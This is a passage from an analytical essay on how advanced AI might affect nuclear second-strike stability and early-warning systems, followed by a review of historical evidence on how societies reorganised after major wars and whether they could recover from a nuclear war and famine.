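The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think second-strike forces were becoming more vulnerable even without advanced AI. In a 2017 article, The New Era of Counterforce, they argued that states protect their weapons mainly by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them, for example on submarines or trucks. More accurate missiles make hardening less useful, and better sensors make hiding more difficult.

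AI could add to this danger by combining large amounts of data from satellites, underwater sensors and other sources, and finding patterns that people would miss. Missile defence could make the problem worse, because a system that could never stop a full attack might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike.

Suppose a state has ten missile submarines and an attacker finds each one independently:

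| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all ten | Average number not found |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.01 |

If an attacker has an independent 90% chance of finding each of a rival's ten submarines, it will miss at least one about two thirds of the time. A single submarine can carry a dozen or more missiles, some with several warheads each, which is enough to destroy many cities. An attacker that destroys 90% of a rival's arsenal may therefore still suffer the worst disaster in its history.

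Even if an attacker has a 99% chance of finding each of a rival's ten submarines, there is almost a one in ten chance that at least one escapes detection. If the rival also has 100 mobile missile launchers, each equally likely to be found, the chance of finding every submarine and launcher falls to about 33%. The attacker would also have to destroy everything it found.

The attacker's successes and failures might not be independent. All ten submarines could have the same noisy type of pump, or the attacker could rely on a single new kind of sensor. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the sensor has a 90% chance of working everywhere and a 10% chance of working nowhere. The attacker still has a 90% chance of finding any particular submarine, but its chance of finding all ten rises from 35% to 90%. So a state that relies on one way of hiding can be much more vulnerable than it would be if the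 chances were independent. But the attacker would also face a 10% chance that every submarine survived.

Similar arithmetic applies to missile defence. If ten warheads survived and the defence had a 95% chance of stopping each independently, at least one would still get through about 40% of the time.

#### Fearon's reply

Fearon doubts that AGI could give a leader enough confidence to attempt a disarming strike. Thousands of sensors, weapons and people would have to work together on the first attempt, and no state could test the whole operation in advance. A simulation might put the chance of success at 99%, but nobody could be sure that the simulation was right.

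The defender would also respond. It could add decoys, move its weapons at random, keep some bombers in the air, and separate its command systems from outside networks. A cyberattack might disable those systems, but probably only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. If missile defences improved, a rival could turn to weapons that avoid them. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because of concern about American defences.

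AI might even help states hide their nuclear forces. The researcher Edward Geist argues that AI could improve deception so much that it would act as a "fog of war machine", according to Lonergan (2025) in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Geist also thinks that combining the sensor data needed for a perfect first strike may be beyond any computer, however intelligent.

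Fearon's case is persuasive for a large and varied arsenal such as America's or Russia's. It is weaker for a small one, especially if AI progress is very fast. A state can deploy decoys fairly quickly but needs years to build a new submarine. Fearon limits his claim to states with well-organised nuclear forces, and he admits that their countermeasures would fail if AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge.

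Nuclear deterrence also protects places such as Taiwan less than it protects China or the United States. Fearon accepts that AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, but he expects AI to benefit defenders more overall, because attackers have to expose themselves when they advance. The third premise is therefore weak for a war that ends in the conquest of a nuclear power, and considerably stronger for a limited war over Taiwan.

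### When leaders fear a first strike

A state may act as if its weapons were vulnerable even when they are safe. Karl Mueller emphasises that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. Brundage warns that a government might feel it had to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear forces.

Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears that the other may strike. He also accepts that measures to restore a second-strike capability can themselves be dangerous. For example, a government that doubted whether its missiles would survive an attack might plan to launch them as soon as it received a warning. That would make the missiles harder to destroy on the ground, but it would also make a false alarm like the one in 1983 far more dangerous.

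This kind of instability could also make leaders more cautious, which is the stability-instability paradox in reverse. In the model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024), an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely, because leaders avoid small wars that they know could easily become nuclear.

AI could make great-power war rarer and still increase the expected number of deaths. Suppose that fear of AI-enabled attacks cut the chance of a war over Taiwan from 10% to 5%, but raised the chance that such a war would become nuclear from 10% to 40%. The chance of a nuclear war over Taiwan would double, from 1% to 2%.

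### AI in warning and command systems

AI might reduce false alarms by comparing satellite images with radar and other data. But almost all alarms could still be false, because nuclear attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm once every 10,000 days. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is about 1%. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that chance would rise to about 9%.

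In a crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack that day at one in a thousand. An alarm from the original system would then imply a 91% chance that an attack was under way. If the leaders had overestimated that initial chance, they would be far too ready to believe a false alarm.

Lonergan thinks AI could both strengthen and weaken deterrence. Faster, more autonomous systems might make a threat to retaliate more believable, but they could also make it harder to reassure an opponent, who might doubt that anyone could stop an attack once the system had started it.

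The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi agreed on a similar principle in 2024. Russia was not a party to either statement. As of 2026, these remain political promises with no inspections to verify them, and Biden is no longer in office. The United States and China could work out the details in their new dialogue, but Lonergan says they have had trouble agreeing on what human control means even for AI-enabled weapons in general.

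A promise that a person will make the final decision also leaves open how much AI may influence it. Petrov distrusted the satellites partly because he could compare their report with what he knew about radar and nuclear strategy. An officer who had only minutes to judge an AI system's warning, and could not see how the system reached it, would find it much harder to check the warning this way.

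## What changed in societies and between states after major wars

If deterrence failed, the survivors might still hope for changes like those that followed earlier wars. After 1945 the rich had a much smaller share of income in most of the countries that had fought, West Germany and Japan grew very fast, and the great powers stopped fighting each other. There is therefore plenty of evidence that societies reorganise after major wars. But some of these changes had other causes, some changes after earlier wars soon reversed, and some were disasters.

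### Taxes and equality

The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* that only violent shocks have ever reduced economic inequality by much. His main modern example is the Second World War. He writes in VoxEU's *Inequality* that the top 1%'s share of income fell by almost a third on average across a dozen countries that took part. That share fell by 6% in New Zealand, a quarter in the United States, half in France and two thirds in Japan.

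War narrows the gap between rich and poor partly by making the rich poorer. Bombing destroys capital, most of which they own, and inflation wipes out their savings. Governments fighting for survival also hold down rents and dividends, while a shortage of workers raises wages for the lowest paid.

In Japan the top 1% received 19.9% of all income in 1938 and 6.4% in 1945, according to the Adam Smith Institute's *Violence is History's Great Leveller*, which repeats Scheidel's figures. *The Evolution of Income Concentration in Japan, 1886-2002* (Moriguchi and Saez, 2006) uses tax records and attributes the wartime collapse mainly to inflation and government controls on income from capital.

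So most of the fall came before the American occupation, which began in late 1945. Under the occupation, the government made landlords sell land to their tenants, broke up the big family-owned conglomerates, and taxed the largest fortunes at up to 90%. Moriguchi and Saez argue that these reforms made the fall hard to reverse. Without them, the war might have reduced inequality only for a while.

Most Japanese people were not richer in 1945, even though they received a larger share of income. The bottom 99%'s share rose from 80.1% to 93.6%, which would have raised their average income by 17% if total income had stayed the same. But output per person in 1945 was roughly half its wartime peak. If average income also halved, the average for the bottom 99% fell by about 42%. They benefited from greater equality only once the economy had recovered.

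High taxes helped keep incomes more equal after the war. In the industrial powers, the top income tax rate typically rose from about 5% in 1914 to 50% in 1918, according to RANE's *The price we pay for better living* (2017). In the United States, it rose from 7% to 77%.

In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue that scholars have overstated the role of democracy and workers' parties in bringing about higher taxes on the rich, and understated the role of mass warfare. Supporters of these taxes had long argued that a rich person misses a dollar less than a poor person does, a view that New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation* calls "the ability to pay doctrine". Mass conscription gave them the more persuasive argument that if the state could take a poor man's labour and perhaps his life, it could also take money from the rich.

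Countries that mobilised mass armies for the First World War raised their top tax rates far more than countries that did not. The need for money does not seem to explain the difference. In Stanford News' *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve and Stasavage say that the countries that most needed money did not tax the rich most. Democracies, where people cared more about equal sacrifice, responded more strongly. Juliana Londoño Vélez also finds that war rather than democracy drove up top rates. She defines a mass mobilisation war as one in which more than 2% of the population served, according to Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015).

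Fear of revolution could have had a similar effect, since the Bolsheviks took power in Russia during the First World War. Conscription also does not always lead to higher taxes on the rich. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) studied up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised these taxes only where the elite lacked the economic resources to prevent it. The rich expect to lose wealth in a war, so they have their own reason to demand lower taxes.

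The increases did not always last, either. By RANE's figures, top tax rates typically fell below 30% in the 1920s, then rose to 65% in the 1940s. They stayed high until the 1970s. As memories of the wars faded, supporters of these taxes were put on the defensive, according to EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's later book. The Second World War therefore raised top rates for about a generation, and the First for a much shorter time.

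#### Sweden

Sweden fought in neither world war, yet it became one of the most equal countries in the world. Inequality fell much faster during the Second World War than afterwards in every country in Scheidel's data except Sweden. By the time that war began, the Social Democrats had been in government almost continuously since 1932, and unions and employers had reached a national agreement on bargaining in 1938.

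Scheidel can reply that the war affected Sweden too. Sweden called up several hundred thousand men and raised taxes because it feared an invasion. Top income shares also fell in Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Switzerland, which stayed out of the fighting. This reply is reasonable for the years from 1939 to 1945 but much less convincing for the decades of peace that followed. If a neutral country's progress also counts as an effect of war, it's very hard to find a case that could refute his theory.

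The economist Daniel Waldenström argues that wealth became more equal in western countries mainly because ordinary people acquired homes and pensions, and that wars and taxes on the rich mattered less. Scheidel accepts that education and technology played a major role. War probably equalised incomes sooner and more abruptly in many countries, but Sweden is good evidence that incomes could become more equal in a country that did not fight.

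### Whether defeat helps an economy grow

The economist Mancur Olson thought that losing a war could make a country richer in the long run. In The Rise and Decline of Nations (1982), he argued that cartels, trade associations, unions and other interest groups accumulate during long periods of stability. Such a group can gain from a policy that harms almost everyone else. If its members earn 1% of national income, they bear only about 1% of the policy's cost to society, so they come out ahead unless that cost is more than a hundred times their gain.

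Dictatorship and foreign occupation destroyed many special-interest groups in Germany and Japan, while Britain's survived. Mancur Olson thought this helped explain why West Germany and Japan grew so much faster than Britain after the war.

A ruined economy can grow fast without any reform. Suppose a war cuts output to half of what it would have been, and output would otherwise have grown by 2% a year. To return to its old path in 20 years, the economy must grow by about 5.6% a year, and to do so in 15 years, by about 6.8%. West Germany's economy grew by about 8% a year in the 1950s, so recovery could explain much of its "economic miracle".

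In a 1977 article, Organski and Kugler compared countries' growth after both world wars with projections of their pre-war growth. The losers fell much further behind their pre-war growth paths than the winners did, but returned to them within 15 to 20 years. Organski and Kugler called this recovery the "phoenix factor".

*Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (2013) looks at the most severe wars after 1920, including civil wars, and finds that the most developed countries recovered within a generation while the least developed fell into poverty traps. A country can rebuild its factories fairly quickly if it still has its engineers, teachers and civil servants, but one that had few of them to begin with may not be able to.

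Recovery is also slow after more typical wars. In *The Price of War*, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied 60 countries over 150 years. They found that a country with a war of average intensity on its own soil loses nearly 10% of its output within about four years, relative to its earlier trend, and takes about 12 years to recover completely. Countries that fight only abroad do not have this loss on average.

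Media freedom, judicial independence and the fairness of elections also get worse in countries where wars are fought, and they stay worse. This is a problem for Olson's argument, because weak courts and unfair elections usually help privileged groups. If he is right about Germany and Japan, the reason is probably total defeat and a long occupation, which few wars bring.

#### Aid, occupation and catching up

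The American Marshall Plan gave western Europe about $13 billion from 1948 to 1952. Britain received more of it than any other country and still grew more slowly than West Germany, so the amount of aid cannot explain the difference in their growth. Aid could still have helped by paying for scarce imports at a critical moment and encouraging governments to open up trade.

Occupation brought other advantages. The United States protected West Germany and Japan, let them sell to its huge market, and bought supplies from Japanese firms during the Korean War. But occupation did not remove every old interest group. In Japan, most civil servants kept their jobs, and many firms from the former conglomerates later regrouped around the same banks.

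Japan's economy kept growing by 9% or 10% a year until the early 1970s, well after it had regained its pre-war path. By then it was catching up with the United States, partly by adopting American technology. The reforms probably helped, but so did having room to catch up. Spain also grew very fast in the 1960s, although it had stayed out of the world war and its dictatorship was still in place.

In a study for the International Monetary Fund of conflicts since 1946, Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026) find that countries where peace lasted had regained only about half of their lost output five years later. Where fighting resumed, output did not recover at all. Bosnia and Rwanda, which were among the fastest to recover, received aid averaging about 20% of national income a year for the first five years. Most of these conflicts were civil wars in poorer countries, so they are a weak guide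 to how a defeated great power would recover, but they are a good reason not to treat the recoveries of West Germany and Japan as typical.

#### Japan's bombed cities

American bombers destroyed about 2.2 million buildings in 66 Japanese cities. Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, asked whether the worst-hit cities stayed smaller than they would otherwise have been. Let e be the change in a city's relative size that the bombing caused, and ρ the fraction of that change that remains years later. The city's growth after the war, compared with other cities, then includes

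(ρ − 1)e.

Davis and Weinstein found that ρ, the share of a city's wartime loss that it never recovers, was close to 0, meaning that cities grew back by almost as much as they had lost. They returned to their pre-war trends in only about two decades, according to Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*. In a later study of 114 cities and eight manufacturing industries, Davis and Weinstein found that a city typically regained even the particular industries it had before.

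Wartime bombing gave Japan a chance to relocate its people and industries, but they mostly returned to their old locations. This is remarkable evidence of recovery, but almost the opposite of reorganisation. The result concerns each city's size relative to the others, so it would hold even if the whole country had stayed poor. West German cities recovered in a similar way, but Broadstreet reports that East German cities did not. Their post-war governments probably explain that difference more than the bombing does.

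### Stronger states and closer communities

According to the sociologist Charles Tilly, "war made the state, and the state made war". European rulers needed money to pay soldiers, so they counted their subjects, set up tax offices and hired officials. In return for taxes, they often had to give their subjects rights or a voice in parliament. Rulers who raised too little money lost territory to rulers who raised more. By Tilly's count, Europe had about 500 independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900.

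Britain's income tax fits his account fairly well. The government introduced it in 1799 to pay for war with France. Parliament abolished it in 1816, soon after the war ended, then brought it back in 1842, when Britain faced a budget deficit but no comparable war. Britain had learned during the war that such a tax could work, and a peacetime government later made it permanent. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States began to deduct income tax directly from most workers' wages, and both have done so ever since.

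Tilly's process works only if weak states disappear or learn from stronger ones. Since 1945 very few states have disappeared through conquest, and Balima and colleagues find that wars tend to weaken a government's ability to collect taxes. The sociologist Miguel Centeno found that governments in nineteenth-century Latin America paid for wars mainly with loans and customs duties and ended up with debts instead of strong administrations. War seems to strengthen a state mainly when it already controls its territory and can tax its people. Even then, the government can use its new powers to oppress them.

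War also changes how people treat each other. Michal Bauer and five co-authors reviewed nearly 20 studies, with evidence from more than 40 countries, in *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016). They found that people who had been through more violence tended to cooperate more with others in their community. In Sierra Leone, for example, people from families that had suffered more in the civil war were more likely to attend community meetings and vote.

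In experiments where people divided small rewards between themselves and others, those with more experience of war were often more generous or more concerned with equality. This may be because people learn to depend on their neighbours when the state can't protect them. War may not have caused all of the difference, though, since the most cooperative people may be more likely to survive or to stay in the area. Bauer and his co-authors consider this kind of bias and do not think it explains the whole pattern.

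A more serious limitation is that the extra generosity may extend only to one's own group. Bauer and his co-authors find some signs of this, and they warn that closer cooperation within a group need not make peace more likely. For example, the cooperation that helps a village repair its well might also help it fight the next village.

### Why two peace settlements lasted and one failed

A winning state has its own version of the commitment problem. Weaker states have reason to fear its strength, and it cannot easily convince them that it won't exploit them. In After Victory (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry argues that the most successful winners have solved this by joining institutions that limit how they use their power and give other states a voice. In return, the other states accept their leadership. The winner gives up some power while it is strong and gets an order that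 may still protect its interests when it is weaker.

Ikenberry applies this to the settlements after the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars.

| Settlement | Treatment of the main losers | Role of the leading winner | Next great-power war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1815 | France paid an indemnity and accepted foreign troops until 1818, then rejoined the other great powers | Britain helped to set up regular meetings but drew back in the 1820s | 1853 |
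| 1919 | Germany lost territory, had to disarm and owed reparations; it joined the League of Nations in 1926 and left in 1933 | The United States never joined the League | 1939 |
| 1945 | The winners occupied Germany and Japan and divided Germany; West Germany and Japan later became American allies | The United States stayed in Europe and Asia with troops, trade and alliances | None, unless China counts as a great power in the Korean War |

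The 1919 settlement, whose failure many people blame on its harshness, was much milder than the settlement of 1945. Germany lost about a quarter of its pre-war territory, around 12 million Germans fled or were expelled from eastern Europe, and foreign armies governed the rest of the country. France also had to pay an indemnity and accept an occupation after 1815.

The bigger difference was that the winners in 1919 imposed terms that Germany wanted to overturn, and then did not keep together the coalition that could have enforced them. The settlement left Germany angry, intact and potentially the strongest country in Europe. The United States and Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, but the US Senate never approved the American promise, and the British one lapsed with it. The Soviet Union was also outside the settlement.

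After the wars that ended in 1815 and 1945, the winners either could enforce their terms or gave the losers a reason to accept them, and for some years both were true. By 1818 France was again one of the five great powers. West Germany joined a common market for coal and steel with France and four other countries in 1952 and entered NATO in 1955. Its leaders then had a lot to lose from trying again to change the international order by force.

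Ikenberry's critics think power explains more than institutions do. In 1815 the great powers were exhausted, and their conservative governments feared revolution at home more than they feared each other. After 1945 western Europe needed American protection from the Soviet Union, and nuclear weapons made war between the two sides extremely dangerous. The Soviet Union kept order in eastern Europe by force, with none of the restraint Ikenberry describes, and this did not lead to a great-power war either.

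Events after the Cold War partly support Ikenberry's argument. When the Soviet threat disappeared in 1991, NATO survived and gained new members, while the Soviet Union's own alliance had fallen apart. States seem to have valued the American order for more than protection from the Soviet army. But his argument is better at explaining why allies stay together than why rivals do not fight.

Three settlements are also too few to rule out chance as the reason peace lasted longer after some than others. If the risk of a great-power war were always 2% a year, there would be a 46% chance of getting through the 38 years from 1815 to 1853 without one, and a 33% chance of a war within 20 years of 1919. The settlements may still have differed in how well they kept the peace, but the dates of the wars alone can't prove it.

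### Germany and Europe after 1918

Germany reorganised more thoroughly after the First World War than almost anyone had expected. The emperor abdicated, women got the vote, and employers accepted unions and an eight-hour day. The new republic had one of the most democratic constitutions in the world and introduced unemployment insurance in 1927. After ten years, the reorganisation might have looked like a success.

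The republic also inherited the costs of the war. Germany had paid for the fighting largely by borrowing, and the winners then demanded reparations. When Germany fell behind on these in 1923, France and Belgium occupied its main industrial region, the Ruhr. The German government printed money to pay workers there to strike. By November 1923 one American dollar was worth about 4.2 trillion marks, and savings held in cash or government bonds were almost worthless. The inflation levelled wealth to some extent by ruining many lenders, but it also wiped out much of the middle class's savings.

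The Nazis did not take power until 1933. Germany stabilised its currency and negotiated lower reparations payments, and its economy grew again in the later 1920s. The Nazis won less than 3% of the vote in the 1928 election. After the Depression had put about six million people out of work, they won 37% in July 1932, and Hitler became chancellor the following January. So the war and the peace treaty made a dictatorship more likely, but not inevitable.

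Hitler's government reversed much of the earlier reorganisation. It abolished free unions and froze wages while an arms boom raised profits. The richest 1% benefited most, at least until 1938, when the data on German incomes end.

Shanker Satyanath, Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found in 2017 that people joined the Nazi party faster in German towns with more clubs and associations. Many of these clubs, such as choirs and animal breeders' societies, had nothing to do with politics or the war, but they helped members recruit their friends. The kind of civic life that Bauer and his co-authors found after civil wars can therefore also help a violent movement grow.

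Austria, Hungary and Poland had hyperinflation, as Germany did, and Russia had a revolution, a civil war and a famine. Italy was on the winning side, but Mussolini became its prime minister in 1922. Most of the new states in central and eastern Europe began as democracies, but most were under authoritarian rule by the late 1930s. Finland remained a democracy, as did Czechoslovakia until Germany broke it up. The Second World War began only 21 years after the first ended.

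People who expect a reset usually have the years after 1945 in mind. The years after 1918 are at least as relevant, because they show what can happen when societies reorganise without security, a stable currency or agreement between the winners. They also make 1945 a less straightforward example, because the leaders who designed the later settlement had seen the earlier one fail, and part of what they achieved came from trying to avoid the same mistakes.

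### The societies that drop out of the record

Much of the evidence for recovery comes from countries that survived. Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire ceased to exist after losing the First World War, so no one can measure how fast either recovered. Tilly's 25 European states survived a contest that eliminated hundreds of others. Surveys of war survivors likewise can't include the people the war killed.

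Researchers also need good statistics, which ruined countries often stop collecting. Suppose only three in ten defeated societies rebuild successfully, and researchers study all the successes but only a third of the failures. About 56% of the cases they study will then be successes, and a reader who knew only those cases would think recovery was more likely than not.

Paraguay seldom appears in discussions of post-war renewal. By many estimates it lost more than half of its people in the war of 1864–70, although historians dispute the figure. Before the war it was a fairly independent country with some industry, and it became one of the poorest in South America. Germany and Japan lost far smaller shares of their populations in the Second World War and kept most of their skilled workers.

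### Similar reforms in peacetime

Many changes that people associate with the world wars had started before them or took place elsewhere without them. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 and Finland in 1906. Germany introduced health insurance and pensions in the 1880s, and Britain began paying old-age pensions in 1909. Scheidel points out that in the United States, the Depression and the New Deal of the 1930s made incomes more equal before the country entered the Second World War.

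War may still have brought such reforms sooner. The British and American governments had refused women the vote for decades before 1914, and both gave way during the First World War or soon after it. But if a reform would have come 20 years later anyway, the war added only 20 years of its benefits. Nobody knows how long the reforms would have taken in peacetime, and it probably would have varied by country.

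States can also change the rules between them without a great-power war. From 1989 to 1991, the communist governments of eastern Europe fell, Germany reunified and the Soviet Union broke up, a reorganisation as large as many that followed wars. There was violence in some places, especially Romania and later Yugoslavia, but far less than in either world war.

The deaths from major wars are much easier to count than the benefits. The Second World War killed at least 60 million people, including about 27 million in the Soviet Union and about 3 million in Japan.

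Poland lost about one in six of its people in the Second World War. According to VoxEU, the income share of its top 1% more than halved between 1935 and 1947 and halved again by 1955. This makes Poland one of the clearest cases of levelling in Scheidel's account. Poland also came under a communist dictatorship, which lasted until 1989 and ended through negotiations and an election.

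## Whether societies could reorganise after a war with nuclear weapons and advanced AI

The societies that reorganised most successfully after 1945 had outside help, skilled people and workers with bargaining power. A war fought with nuclear weapons and advanced AI could remove all three. Reorganisation after earlier wars gives little reason to expect it after the next one unless the conditions are similar.

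### Whether ordinary people could still bargain

Scheidel (2017), the historian who did most to link equality with violent shocks, does not expect another war to level incomes as the world wars did. Even if one came, he says in *The only conquerors of inequality are the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse*, "it wouldn't be a mass mobilization war that lasts for years". Low wages rose in the Second World War partly because the armed forces took so many workers, with about a tenth of Americans serving at some point.

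A government that fights mainly with missiles and drones needs fewer soldiers, and one with advanced AI may also need fewer factory and office workers. Without conscription, reformers would lose the argument for taxing the rich that Scheve and Stasavage emphasise. A strike is also a weaker threat if machines can do the strikers' jobs.

The next war may last longer than Scheidel expects. Russia and Ukraine have both mobilised hundreds of thousands of people for a war that has gone on for more than four years, despite the widespread use of drones. But the more of the fighting and production AI takes over, the less ordinary people would gain from even a long war.

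In *The Great Leveler*, Scheidel makes the more extreme claim that "only all-out thermonuclear war" might fundamentally reset the distribution of resources. *Is Nuclear War the Only Cure for Inequality?*, an opinion column in Scientific American, attacks this as fatalism and quotes the economist Gregory Clark's objection that Scheidel has found regularities in history without understanding what produces them. Clark's objection seems too harsh in the case of plague, where the process is fairly clear. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people but left the fields and buildings intact. Workers became scarce relative to land, so real wages rose by about 150% in places like England while rents fell. The gains disappeared when the population recovered.

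A simple model shows why a nuclear war would be different. Suppose workers receive 60% of everything an economy produces. Under a standard assumption about production, wages are then proportional to

(K/L)^0.4,

where L is the number of workers and K the amount of land and capital they have to work with. If half the workers die and K stays the same, wages rise by about 32%. If K also halves, wages do not change, and if K falls by 80%, they drop by about 31%. A nuclear war would burn factories and might leave much of the world's farmland too cold for crops, so K could easily fall further than L. Anyone who owned good land in a warm country could become very rich.

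A thermonuclear war could still make people more equal by ruining the rich, who have the most to lose when a state collapses. That equality could mean everyone going hungry, which is presumably not what people who hope for a post-war reset want. Scheidel does not recommend war as a way to reduce inequality. According to *Is catastrophe the only cure for inequality?* (Eaton, 2017), his book ends with a reminder that equality has almost always been "brought forth in sorrow".

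### Who would pay for rebuilding and who would govern

The Marshall Plan cost the United States about $150 billion in today's money, and rebuilding after the Second World War cost trillions in all, according to Clare's profile for 80,000 Hours. He thinks rebuilding after a much larger war could cost tens of trillions of dollars, with fewer intact economies to pay for it. A war between the United States and China might leave both in need of help, and together they now produce more than two fifths of the world's output. If India, Brazil and others stayed out of the fighting, they could lend the two countries money, but they would have lost their biggest customers.

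Someone also has to run the reconstruction. The United States sent several hundred thousand troops to Japan and governed mainly through Japanese officials. It could do this only because Japan had surrendered. A government that still has nuclear weapons is very unlikely to let a foreign army occupy its country. If the next great-power war stops before a nuclear exchange, both governments will probably survive, and so will the institutions reformers would want to change. After a nuclear exchange, there may be no victor with an army and money to spare.

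Survivors would need skills and records too. In the Second World War, officials had time to move children, archives and some factories out of the cities before the worst bombing. A missile attack could destroy many cities within an hour, along with their universities, hospitals and land registries. Copies of many records exist abroad. Losing the rest might make land reform easier, since the old owners could not prove what they had owned, but it could just as easily lead to armed disputes over land.

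### How many people would starve

In a large nuclear war, famine could kill many more people than the explosions. Burning cities might send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight and disrupt the climate for about a decade. In 2022 Lili Xia and her colleagues used models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would then have no food:

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads used | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
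|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column gives the number of people who would starve if everyone else received just enough food to survive. The largest war in the table is between Russia and the United States with its allies, and all the others are between India and Pakistan. The three wars with 250 warheads differ in the power of the weapons. Three or four years after the largest war, the world's main crops yield about 90% fewer calories. The 5.3 billion people who would starve are about 80% of the 2010 population that Xia's team used.

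These estimates assume that countries stop trading food and still feed livestock half the grain they do now. If people instead ate all the crops now used as feed, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The number of people who starved, from almost nobody to 2.5 billion, would then depend on how well governments cooperated.

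Sharing food would not be enough after the largest war. Preliminary work by ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after disasters, suggests that ending livestock farming and biofuel production, cutting waste and rationing stored food could roughly triple the supply of calories. But this estimate leaves out damage to power grids and transport, and rationing would be very hard without them. Australia and New Zealand would probably have more food per person than most countries, and might also receive many refugees.

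Scientists disagree about how much soot would rise. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts Xia's estimates with those of Reisner and colleagues, who expect burning cities to produce less soot and spread it less widely. Critics of Reisner's team say it modelled an area with too little to burn. Luisa Rodriguez, who has researched nuclear winter and recovery from collapse, put the chance that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would cause a severe nuclear winter at about 11%. Clare lowered this to about 5% because Rodriguez's figure took the more pessimistic climate research at face value.

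The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested, does not settle the dispute. The committee did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive fallout and did not estimate deaths. It proposed that researchers study wars with one, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. The largest of these is less than half the size of the largest war in the table, partly because the committee expects a country to hold back about half of its arsenal.

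Any prediction about famine after a nuclear war depends on how modern cities would burn, what the smoke would contain and how people would respond. According to the National Academies, scientists know much less about these than about the climate, which they understand fairly well.

The amount of soot also matters for reconstruction. Countries outside the war could send food and engineers if little soot rose into the atmosphere. If a lot did, they would be struggling to feed their own people, and no country could help others rebuild as the United States did after 1945.

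### Kahn's case that survivors could rebuild

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, argued in On Thermonuclear War (1960) that not every nuclear war would be the end of the world. He listed possible outcomes for the United States, which then had about 180 million people, from 2 million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. He thought these outcomes differed enough to justify preparing shelters and supplies for the less terrible ones.

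Kahn divided the United States into the big cities, which an enemy would probably destroy, and the small towns and countryside, which he thought could survive without the cities and rebuild them in about ten years. A Common Dreams opinion piece that compares the leaders of AI companies to Kahn quotes his claim that a nuclear war would still allow "normal and happy lives for the majority of survivors and their descendants". Kahn expected more cancer and genetic disease, but pointed out that people already lived with both.

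The science writer James Newman called Kahn's book "a moral tract on mass murder" and could hardly believe that its author existed. Newman's horror is understandable, and a government that believed Kahn might take more risks, but neither shows that Kahn was wrong about recovery.

The factual objections are more damaging. Kahn wrote more than twenty years before scientists began to study nuclear winter, so he assumed that survivors could plant crops the following spring. He also assumed that they would still have a working government, money that people accepted, and stockpiles that the United States never built up on the scale he wanted. His best point remains valid, because a war that leaves 255 million people without food is far less terrible than one that leaves 5.3 billion without it, and stored food could save many of them. But he was writing about restoring the country that existed before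 the war. Even if he had been right, the survivors might have spent the ten or hundred years of recovery rebuilding what they had lost rather than reorganising their society.

### Whether civilisation would recover from a collapse

Most people who study recovery ask whether humanity would survive a collapse and eventually rebuild an industrial civilisation. This is a much lower bar than a fairer society within one lifetime. Rodriguez considered a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people and left about 800,000. Suppose the survivors lived in n separate groups and each group had a chance d of dying out, independently of the others. The chance of extinction would be

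dⁿ.

If 80 groups each had a 90% chance of dying out, and their fates were independent, the chance of all of them dying out would be about 1 in 4,600. But even a 1% chance of something that would kill all of them, such as an engineered disease or an unusually long winter, would raise the risk of extinction to at least 1%.

The philosopher William MacAskill also thinks civilisation would probably recover. In What We Owe the Future (2022), he describes how quickly the people of Hiroshima rebuilt their city after the atomic bomb. The example is better evidence for Kahn's view of a single city than for recovery from a global collapse, because the rest of Japan still existed and could help.

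Farming seems possible after a collapse, since survivors would have domesticated crops and animals that early farmers took thousands of years to breed. If 90% of people died, the remaining 800 million would be about as many as lived in 1750, when farmers had neither tractors nor synthetic fertiliser. But most people in 1750 knew how to farm by hand, and few people in rich countries do now. Survivors would also have to get through the cold years after the war before those skills would help much.

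People disagree more about fuel. The first industrial economies depended on coal, and miners have already dug up much of what was easiest to reach. MacAskill worries that burning what remains near the surface would make a second industrial revolution harder. In The Precipice (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord says he thinks survivors could get coal from abandoned mines more easily than people in the eighteenth century could mine it, and could reuse iron from ruins more easily than smelt it from ore. Survivors could also use hydropower and charcoal, though no large country has industrialised with those alone.

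Survivors would at least know that electricity, antibiotics and vaccines were possible, and they would have books explaining them. But many skills are not in books, and a chip factory also depends on thousands of specialists and suppliers in several countries. Surviving libraries would therefore help people make soap and steam engines much sooner than computers.

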